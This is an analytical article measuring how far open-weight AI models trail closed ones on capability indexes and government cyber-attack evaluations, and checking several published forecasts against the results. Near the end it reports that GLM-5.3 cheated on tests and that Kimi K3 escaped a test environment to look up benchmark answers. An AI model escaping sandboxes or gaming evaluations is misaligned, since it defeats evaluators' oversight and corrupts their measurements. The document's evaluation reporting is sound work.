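In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag and projected that it would reach zero on about 3 December. He doubted the forecast because the lag wasn't shrinking on most of the tests he checked. On 3 December the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka published a measurement that put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind closed models. Raschka used a different index, but on Dborin's the model was still about 72 days behind.

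### How Dborin got the date

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, measured the backward-looking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag began to shrink around the summer of 2024. Dborin drew a line of best fit through the results and extended it to zero.

The forecast roughly assumes that the lag falls in a straight line from ten months in December 2024 to zero in December 2026, or by about 0.42 months every month. Throughout those two years, open models would need to repeat closed models' progress about 42% faster than closed models made it.

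The post is partly a joke. After suggesting that readers cash in their pensions, Dborin repeated the calculation on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag stayed almost constant, at just under five months, for the whole period.

The lag on the coding index fell far more than any other, from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags grew moderately. If coding was one of the 18 measures and its lag fell by 13.5 months, the other 17 lags had to grow by an average of only $13.5/17 \approx 0.8$ months to keep the overall average flat.

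Averaging the lags on separate tests also differs from measuring the lag on an average score. On a composite index, an open model's excellent coding score can make up for a poor science score. When each test has its own lag, a model that leads in coding has a lag of zero there, however large its lead, so its coding result can't cancel a long lag in science. Averages of separate lags therefore tend to be longer, and they reach zero only if open models catch up on every test.

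### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo

On 3 December Raschka found that Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, two days old, with 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level on 9 June, 177 days before 3 December. Ergo's lag would be somewhat shorter if the count excluded the time when customers couldn't use Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) listed as unavailable on 16 June.

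For the forecast to come true, an open model had to beat every closed one by 3 December. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, the best closed model, on 9 November, so an open model that only matched it on 3 December would have been 24 days behind.

A forecast of no change would have been much more accurate. The June tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* put the lag at 3.4 months (about 103 days), within ten days of Raschka's figure. Dborin's flat average of just under five months was nearly two months too high, perhaps because it comes from separate tests.

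The uneven progress that Dborin found was still visible in December. Amazon (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro alongside two closed models from the autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| FMR-Bench (Amazon's own engineering tasks) | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

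Kimi beat both closed models on DeepSWE but was far behind them on Terminal-Bench Science and on FMR-Bench, whose tasks Amazon keeps out of its training data. On FMR-Bench, Kimi did only slightly better than GPT-5.5, which dates from April and scored 55.3. So even within software engineering, the lag could be close to zero or several months, depending on the tasks.

### Launch date and weights date

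Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version. Like Epoch AI's index, the Progress Index uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale. Artificial Analysis also uses the Progress Index on its *AI Trends* page to compare open and closed models over time.

The Progress Index is better suited to that purpose, but Dborin's forecast was about the Intelligence Index, so Raschka's result doesn't strictly settle whether the forecast was right. Kimi's scores at launch allow a closer check. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. Artificial Analysis' *Articles* page records that Opus 5.5 had taken first place on 22 September, so the lag runs from that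 date.

The end date also involves a choice between the model's launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The weights then appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Raschka dates them to 4 November.

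| Lag counted to | Progress Index (from Fable 5.1, 1 September) | Intelligence Index (from Opus 5.5, 22 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 23 October | 52 days | 31 days |
| Weights, 4 November | 64 days | 43 days |
| Forecast date, 3 December | 93 days | 72 days |

The lag grew by 29 days between 4 November and 3 December because no better open model came out. Nearly a third of Raschka's 93-day lag is therefore due to the date he measured it.

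The lag of open-weight models has to be measured to the date the weights are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was in effect a closed model until its weights came out, 12 days after launch. If it had beaten all other models at launch, a strict count would have put open-weight models 12 days behind Kimi itself.

Moonshot had done the same with Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives 27 July as the deadline for the weights. Raschka's lag of 95 days for Kimi K3 matches the time from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April to 27 July. The lag of 133 days on Epoch AI's index runs only to the launch, and would be 144 days if counted to 27 July. A difference of eleven or twelve days hardly matters when the lag is a year, but it is about a fifth of a two-month lag.

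### How new index versions change old results

Nobody could have tested Dborin's forecast in December on the June version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists seven versions after v4.1, which came out in June 2026. None of the nine tests in v4.1 remains in the same form. The company replaced some with harder editions, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0, and dropped others.

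These changes move the scores of models that haven't changed. The table combines scores from several of the company's pages, including *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) for April and *Kimi* for the current version. The September score for Fable 5 comes from the company's announcement of v4.3, which The Code, a newsletter archive, reposted.

| Model | v4.0 (April) | v4.1 (June–July) | v4.3 and v4.3.2 (September–October) | v5.0.1 (current) |
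|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 60 | 55 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 54 | 43 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 52 | 44 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | – | 60 | 50 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open) | – | 57 | 44 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | – | – | 55 | 46 |

GPT-5.5 led Kimi K2.6 by 6 points under v4.0 and by 12 under v4.1. Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3 also doubled, from 3 points to 6, between July and September.

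The revision from v4.0 to v4.1 also changed the order of the open models, which affects the tracker because it includes only the 23 of 324 open models that set a record. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days after Kimi K2.6 and scores one point higher under v4.1, so it qualifies, and its 2.2-month lag is the smallest in the tracker. Under v4.0 it scored two points lower than Kimi K2.6 and wouldn't have qualified. The tracker's smallest lag therefore depends on a revision that Artificial Analysis made after both models were out.

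The latest version probably makes Kimi K3.1 Pro look worse against closed models. It gives 15% of the weight to Terminal-Bench Science, which wasn't in the October version. On Amazon's figures, that test alone would cost Kimi about 4.8 points relative to GPT-6 Astra:

$$0.15 \times (67.9 - 35.7) \approx 4.8$$

Kimi led GPT-6 Astra by only two points in October. Artificial Analysis changed other tests at the same time, so this doesn't give the new gap between them, but it shows that a single new test can reverse a close ranking.

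Tracking the lag over a long period also requires scores for old closed models, which new versions of an index often lack. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka (2026) found v5.0 scores for only 15 of the 110 models in his gallery. He keeps v4.3.2 and v5.0 scores in separate fields because a difference between them may come from changes in the tests.

### The tracker's early history

*How far behind is open-source AI?* avoids mixing versions by using v4.1 scores for every model, including those from 2023. But v4.1 consists of tests that are hard for models from 2026, and older models score so low on them that small, partly random differences decide their order.

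On v4.1 scores, a small model called Solar Mini would have been the best open model in early 2024, ahead of Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 2 70B and Qwen-72B, which were all stronger at the time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* sensibly excludes Solar Mini by hand, but other early results could be wrong in less obvious ways.

The peak of 9.8 months is questionable because it comes from matching DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, with Claude 3 Opus, which scores about six points lower on Epoch AI's index.

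If Claude 3 Opus had scored slightly lower on v4.1 and the first closed model to match DeepSeek V3 had been Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, DeepSeek V3's lag would have been 6.2 months. The next table shows how this would change the date on which the lag reaches zero, using straight lines from DeepSeek V3 to one of the two latest notable results in the tracker.

| Lag of DeepSeek V3 | Line through DeepSeek V4 Pro (2.2 months, April 2026) | Line through GLM-5.2 (3.4 months, June 2026) |
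|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | September 2026 | March 2027 |
| 6.2 months | January 2027 | March 2028 |

Lines through two points are cruder than Dborin's fit, which used the whole series. But if he used retroactive scores, his series had the same weakness, because the slope of any such line depends heavily on the early models.

The Progress Index shows no comparable fall in the lag. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A line of best fit through these four figures falls by about eight days a year and reaches zero in 2037. That date is no more believable than December 2026, but both are based on the same company's test results.

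### Why a straight line was a poor method

The forecast did well at first. Kimi K3 scored 57 under v4.1, and the only closed model to have reached that level by June was Fable 5, from 9 June. Kimi K3 was therefore 48 days behind on 27 July, close to the 54 days given by a rough line from ten months to zero. In the summer, it was reasonable to think the forecast was on course.

The line becomes a poor forecast as it approaches zero. A lag measured by looking back can't be negative, and it grows by a day each day between open releases. A line of best fit follows the average lag, which can be zero only if every measured lag is zero. For that to happen, open models would always have to lead or match each new closed model on the day of its release. Copying a closed model's advances also takes time, which keeps the lag above zero.

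Extended to December 2027, the rough version of the line gives a lag of minus five months, which would mean that closed models needed another five months to match what open models had already achieved. Open developers' record of catching up doesn't suggest that they would then pull ahead at the same speed.

A line can also mistake a one-off change for a lasting trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Suppose open models trailed by ten months before such a change and then stayed the same number of points behind. Closed models would now cover those points in less time, so the lag would eventually settle at

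$$\frac{10}{1.9} \approx 5.3 \text{ months.}$$

The lag would fall by 0.9 months each month for 5.3 months, then stop at just over five months. A forecaster who fitted a line to that fall would expect the lag to reach zero about 11 months after the change. The fall in the tracker began later, so this probably isn't its main cause, but the same thing happens whenever closed models speed up.

### Forecasting scores instead

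A better method is to forecast the scores of open and closed models separately and calculate the lag from them. The scores need to be on a scale that stays the same when tests change. Ho and colleagues make simple forecasts of future capabilities from a fitted scale of this kind, and the pseudonymous blogger datamager has built another such scale from Artificial Analysis' published results.

datamager set OpenAI's o1 at 1200 and left existing scores fixed when new tests came in. In the summer of 2026, the best closed model on this scale was GPT-5.6 Sol, with 1900, and Kimi K3 was 54 points behind it. The blog gives two possible rates of progress for the frontier, 302 and 519 points a year, and calls the resulting scores projections and not predictions.

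Those rates can be used to test a claim that open models will catch up. Open models reached 1571 in January 2026 and 1846 in July, a gain of 275 points in about six months, or 550 a year. If they kept up that pace from mid-July, the time needed to draw level would be

$$\frac{54}{550 - 302} \approx 0.22 \text{ years} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{54}{550 - 519} \approx 1.7 \text{ years.}$$

The first answer gives a date in early October 2026, and the second gives one in April 2028. Forecasting scores can still produce a bad forecast, since the slower closed pace would have given an even earlier date than Dborin's. But forecasting them shows that the date depends on whether closed models keep improving quickly and whether open models can sustain a pace measured over only six months.

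Progress in closed models sped up. Their highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 162 in June to 174 in November, nearly twice the average pace since September 2024. A change in Epoch AI's scoring may account for a small part of that rise.

Smooth rates also leave out the timing of releases. A fuller forecast would simulate many futures, varying each side's rate of progress, time between releases and size of improvement. It would also include the delay between a model's launch and the publication of its weights. Each simulated future would give a lag for 3 December, and the forecaster could report a range and the probability that an open model leads on that day.

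Even that forecast would need to specify an index that will still exist on that date. In the summer, datamager estimated that two tests in the Intelligence Index, SciCode and τ³-Banking, would remain useful past 2028, but Artificial Analysis had removed both by the end of October.

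## The lag in cyber capabilities

In tests of hacking ability during 2026, the best open-weight models mostly trailed closed ones by about four to seven months. On 16 June, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, had assumed a lag of 8 to 12 months. The technology writer Ramez Naam replied that it was about four, which was closer to the test results. Mollick also forecast when open models would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and whether that forecast was right depends on what counts as reaching that level.

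### The forecasts of 16 June

Mollick estimated that defenders, the people who secure software and networks, had 4 to 8 months before open models reached the level of Claude Mythos. That range runs from 16 October 2026 to 16 February 2027.

Mollick assumed a lag of 8 to 12 months. Both ends of this window are four months earlier than that, so he must have started counting in about mid-February. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and restricted access to it, on 7 April. Mollick may have counted from when Anthropic finished the model, or he may have rounded. Counted from the announcement, that lag would have ended between December 2026 and April 2027.

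Both men's figures were close to published estimates, though none of those estimates was specifically about hacking. In May, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall lag at eight months, and the news site CyberScoop gave the usual lag as six to eight months. Naam's figure of four months equals Epoch AI's average for general capability in 2026.

There was also good reason to expect a longer wait for an open equivalent of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. If open models had kept improving steadily, four months behind the trend, they would have needed about $4 + 7 = 11$ months to match the model. Mollick's range would then have been right and Naam's figure far too short. So the main uncertainty in June was whether open developers could make a similar jump.

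### Narrow tasks and a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute published its first public analysis of the lag in July. It tested two open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in two ways.

One was a set of 70 narrow tasks. A person with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 require roughly one to three years of experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI left 26 tasks out of its full set to compare the results with those of older models.

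The other test was a "cyber range", a simulated network that a model tries to take over without human help. This range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open model | Test | Closed model at about its level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
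| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 7 months or more |

AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months comes from GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. The figure for V4 on narrow tasks may be too low. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, places V4 between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If V4 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5, a closed model released before Opus 4.5 may have matched it, and the lag could be anywhere from 5 to about 8.5 months.

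GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. The match is convincing at the easier levels, but the expert level has only eight tasks, so a single task changes the score there by 12.5 percentage points.

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking seems to have shrunk. The 17-benchmark study, by contrast, found that the lag on general benchmarks has grown since early 2025. Both trends can be real, but AISI ran its 2025 evaluations internally, and outsiders can't check how comparable they are with the later ones.

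AISI's result covered the level closed models had reached by February 2026, and AISI said it did not predict whether open models would match the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Kimi K3 and the leading American models

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones and ExploitBench a week after the model's launch in July, before its weights came out. ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, built from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for how far it progresses towards an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores.

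| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks completed to the highest level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

These score gaps can't easily be turned into months of lag. Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the agencies didn't name the American models, so their release dates are unknown.

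The network test does allow a rough estimate. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, and Kimi K3 completed it in one of its ten runs. A reasonable estimate of the lag for completing the range at least once is 111 days, or 3.6 months, counted from 7 April to 27 July, the deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights. The lag was this short even though Kimi K3 was 44 points behind on the other test.

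Kimi K3's one success in ten runs is weak evidence, however. A model that completes the range 5% of the time would still have a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. Mythos Preview was also much more reliable by then. In the spring, AISI found that a newer version of it completed the range in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's one complete run also raised its average to 17 steps, while its other nine runs averaged about 15.

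CAISI also estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability, but because of how Moonshot hosted the model, it used only ExploitBench results. Its estimates for the other models used a wider range of tasks. If Kimi K3 is unusually weak at building exploits, its estimate is too low. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, describes the model as substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, although Kimi K3 did not turn its vulnerability research into a confirmed security impact.

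The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the large gap on ExploitBench. US officials had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests. Training data taken from Claude would therefore contain plenty of programming but little about exploits. This explanation fits the July results, but Moonshot's next model gives some reason to doubt it.

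### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI has a version of its capability index for cybersecurity, the Cyber ECI. It originally combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit. In October, the best open model on it was GLM-5.3, Zhipu's successor to GLM-5.2, and Barry put the lag at 6 to 7 months. Mantell and Stewart give the scores:

| Model | Released | Cyber ECI |
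|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, restricted) | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | By September 2026 | 171 |

The lag of 6 to 7 months is counted back from October, when Epoch AI published the comparison, and not from the release of GLM-5.3, which was in August according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). When GLM-5.3 came out, it was only 3.8 to 4.8 months behind Mythos Preview, the first closed model in the table to score at least 160. The exact figure depends on the day in August. The lag is about two weeks shorter if Mythos Preview is left out because of its restricted release and the count starts from GPT-5.5 in late April.

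On this basis, the Cyber ECI roughly matches AISI's result for GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks. The difference between "about four months" and "six to seven months" comes mostly from two months in which no better open model appeared on Epoch AI's index.

Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Closed models rose from 157 to 165 in about five weeks, so GLM-5.3's lag would be practically the same whether its true score was 158 or 165. But an error in its score would matter a great deal in judging whether it had reached the level of Mythos Preview, which scored five points higher.

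### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

In December AISI reported that an open model had matched a closed model from after the April jump. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's new model performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new cyber ranges. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results of the individual runs:

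| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, 23 steps | Completed 3 of 10 runs, average step 20 | Completed 2 of 10 runs, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Completed 1 of 10 runs | Completed none, best run reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Completed none of 12 runs | Completed none of 12 runs |

The first two ranges are better protected than The Last Ones, and in Doing Life Advanced the model starts outside the network. Zero Energy is harder still because its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

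AISI estimates the lag at about four and a half months, counting from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5 on 9 June to the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The weights came out on 4 November, so the open-weight lag was 148 days, or 4.9 months. This takes Mythos 5 as the closed frontier in June, but if Mythos Preview could already have done as well in April, the lag was 6.9 months. Either figure supports AISI's conclusion that the gap has broadly held at 4 to 7 months.

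With so few runs, the two models could have "comparable" results and still differ in ability. A model with a 50% chance of completing Doing Life on each run would still complete three or fewer of ten runs about 17% of the time. Both models failed Zero Energy completely, so those results hardly help show how far apart they are. AISI says it can't rule out modest differences.

The ranges also leave out exploit development, the area in which Kimi K3 did worst in July. AISI did not test it in December, so that month's result doesn't show that the new model matches Mythos 5 there.

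AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was already in use in late September, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open model would reach its level between late January and late April.

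### How the two forecasts did

The verdict on Mollick's window depends on what "the level of Claude Mythos" means. The table shows four possible meanings, with lags counted from 7 April for Mythos Preview and 9 June for Mythos 5.

| Standard | First open model known to meet it | Time after Mollick's forecast | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes The Last Ones at least once | Kimi K3, late July | 1.3 months | 3.6 months |
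| Builds complete exploits without help, like Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3, August | 1.5–2.5 months | 3.8–4.8 months |
| Matches Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 4.6 months | 4.9 months |
| Matches Mythos Preview's score on the Cyber ECI | None by mid-October | At least 4 months | More than 6 months |

The second row rests on two judgements from people with opposite interests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, which sells closed models, says that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and names GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert builds open models and thinks people exaggerated the danger of Mythos. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he still repeats his view that GLM-5.3 crosses the same threshold "by all measures". "By all measures" is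 too strong, given the five-point gap on Epoch AI's index, but it is telling that both sides agree that GLM-5.3 has crossed the threshold.

An open model met each of the first two standards before mid-October, so Mollick's window opened too late by those measures. An open model met the third less than three weeks after the window opened, so his forecast was right by that standard. The fourth does not settle whether he was right. The third is the best single test because AISI ran both models in the same set-up on whole attacks, although it used Mythos 5 as the comparison and Mollick's window fits Mythos Preview better.

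His assumption that the lag was 8 to 12 months was less accurate than his window. If the window is right and the lag is counted from April, the lag was about seven months. In that case, his window was right only because he also started counting two months earlier, in February. No cyber measurement of a leading open model in 2026 clearly supports a lag as long as he assumed. V4's result on The Last Ones comes closest, at seven months or more, and GLM-5.2 soon did better.

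Naam's figure of four months is near the low end of the measured lags. It fits GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks and GLM-5.3 at its release, but it is about a month too short for Kimi K3.1 Pro and nearly three months too short for GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones. He was more accurate than Mollick, but a company that relied on his figure as an average would have expected open models to catch up somewhat too soon, which is safer for a defender than expecting them too late.

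Neither forecast came with a probability, but Mollick did at least give a range, which says something about his uncertainty.

### Token limits, prices and test set-ups

A token limit could make open models look worse if they need more steps to do the same work, but it doesn't seem to explain the lag on AISI's narrow tasks. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used all 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. More tokens might have helped it past that step.

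The models differed greatly in price even under equal token limits. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4, so one Opus run cost as much as about 71 V4 runs. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

Extra runs help a model that succeeds occasionally, but not one that always stops in the same place. Comparing models at equal cost would probably shorten the measured lag, most of all for models like Kimi K3 that can finish a range but rarely do.

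AISI did little to tune its set-up for the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. It has not estimated how many months this adds to the measured lag. People who download a model can also adapt it to a task, so it may later score higher than it did on release day. Both points suggest that the true lag is shorter than the measured one.

AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards in the Kimi K3 test. In December, AISI did the same for Mythos 5 but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it. This is the right way to compare abilities, but the resulting lag doesn't measure the difference in what ordinary customers can use, because safeguards on the public versions of closed models block some of their hacking ability. A capable open model may therefore give someone without special access abilities that no closed model ever offered them.

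Cheating can distort scores in the other direction. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular had found GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions in some tests. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. If testers count such answers, the open model looks more capable, and the lag looks shorter unless closed models cheat as often. These incidents don't show whether they do. In AISI's December tests, neither model had internet access, so neither could have looked up answers online.

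### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Kimi K3.1 Pro is less capable at hacking than Moonshot AI could have made it. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows initial training. The model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

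Moonshot then compared the two versions on its own exploit-development test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software and allows three attempts per task. Constantin also gives results for two other open models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

This comparison, of a kind developers rarely publish, allows a rough estimate of how much the removal added to the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after Kimi K3. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points in that time. Assuming a constant pace, the 9.5 points Moonshot gave up equal about 16 days of progress.

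Percentages make gains near the top of a test look too small, however. The odds of solving a task are a better scale there, and they are also what CAISI uses. On that scale, the share of the improvement that Moonshot gave up is

$$\frac{\ln\frac{0.905}{0.095} - \ln\frac{0.810}{0.190}}{\ln\frac{0.905}{0.095} - \ln\frac{0.333}{0.667}} \approx 0.27,$$

or about 27 days of progress. The removal therefore cost Moonshot roughly two to four weeks. If AISI had tested the other version, it might have found a lag of about four months instead of nearly five, assuming that skill at building exploits carries over to whole networks.

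Only Moonshot can check these numbers, because it hasn't released the stronger version or the test. It also has a reason to make the reduction look worthwhile, but the reduction it reports looks modest, which is some reason to believe the numbers.

The result also weakens The Decoder's explanation for Kimi K3's poor scores. The model solved 81% of the tasks even without the security data, so most of the improvement apparently came from more training on general work such as coding. A lab may be able to build a model that is good at hacking without Claude's answers about it. Distillation could still explain part of Kimi K3's weakness in July, because its successor had much more training of its own.

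Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If Moonshot keeps to this policy, its models will trail closed ones in hacking ability by at least three months even if it could catch up sooner, so the lag will partly reflect when Moonshot chooses to release its models.

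One company can't limit the capabilities of open models in general by restricting its own. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash beat the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro by almost five points. The removal therefore lowered the best open score by 4.8 points, about half as much as it lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's own score.
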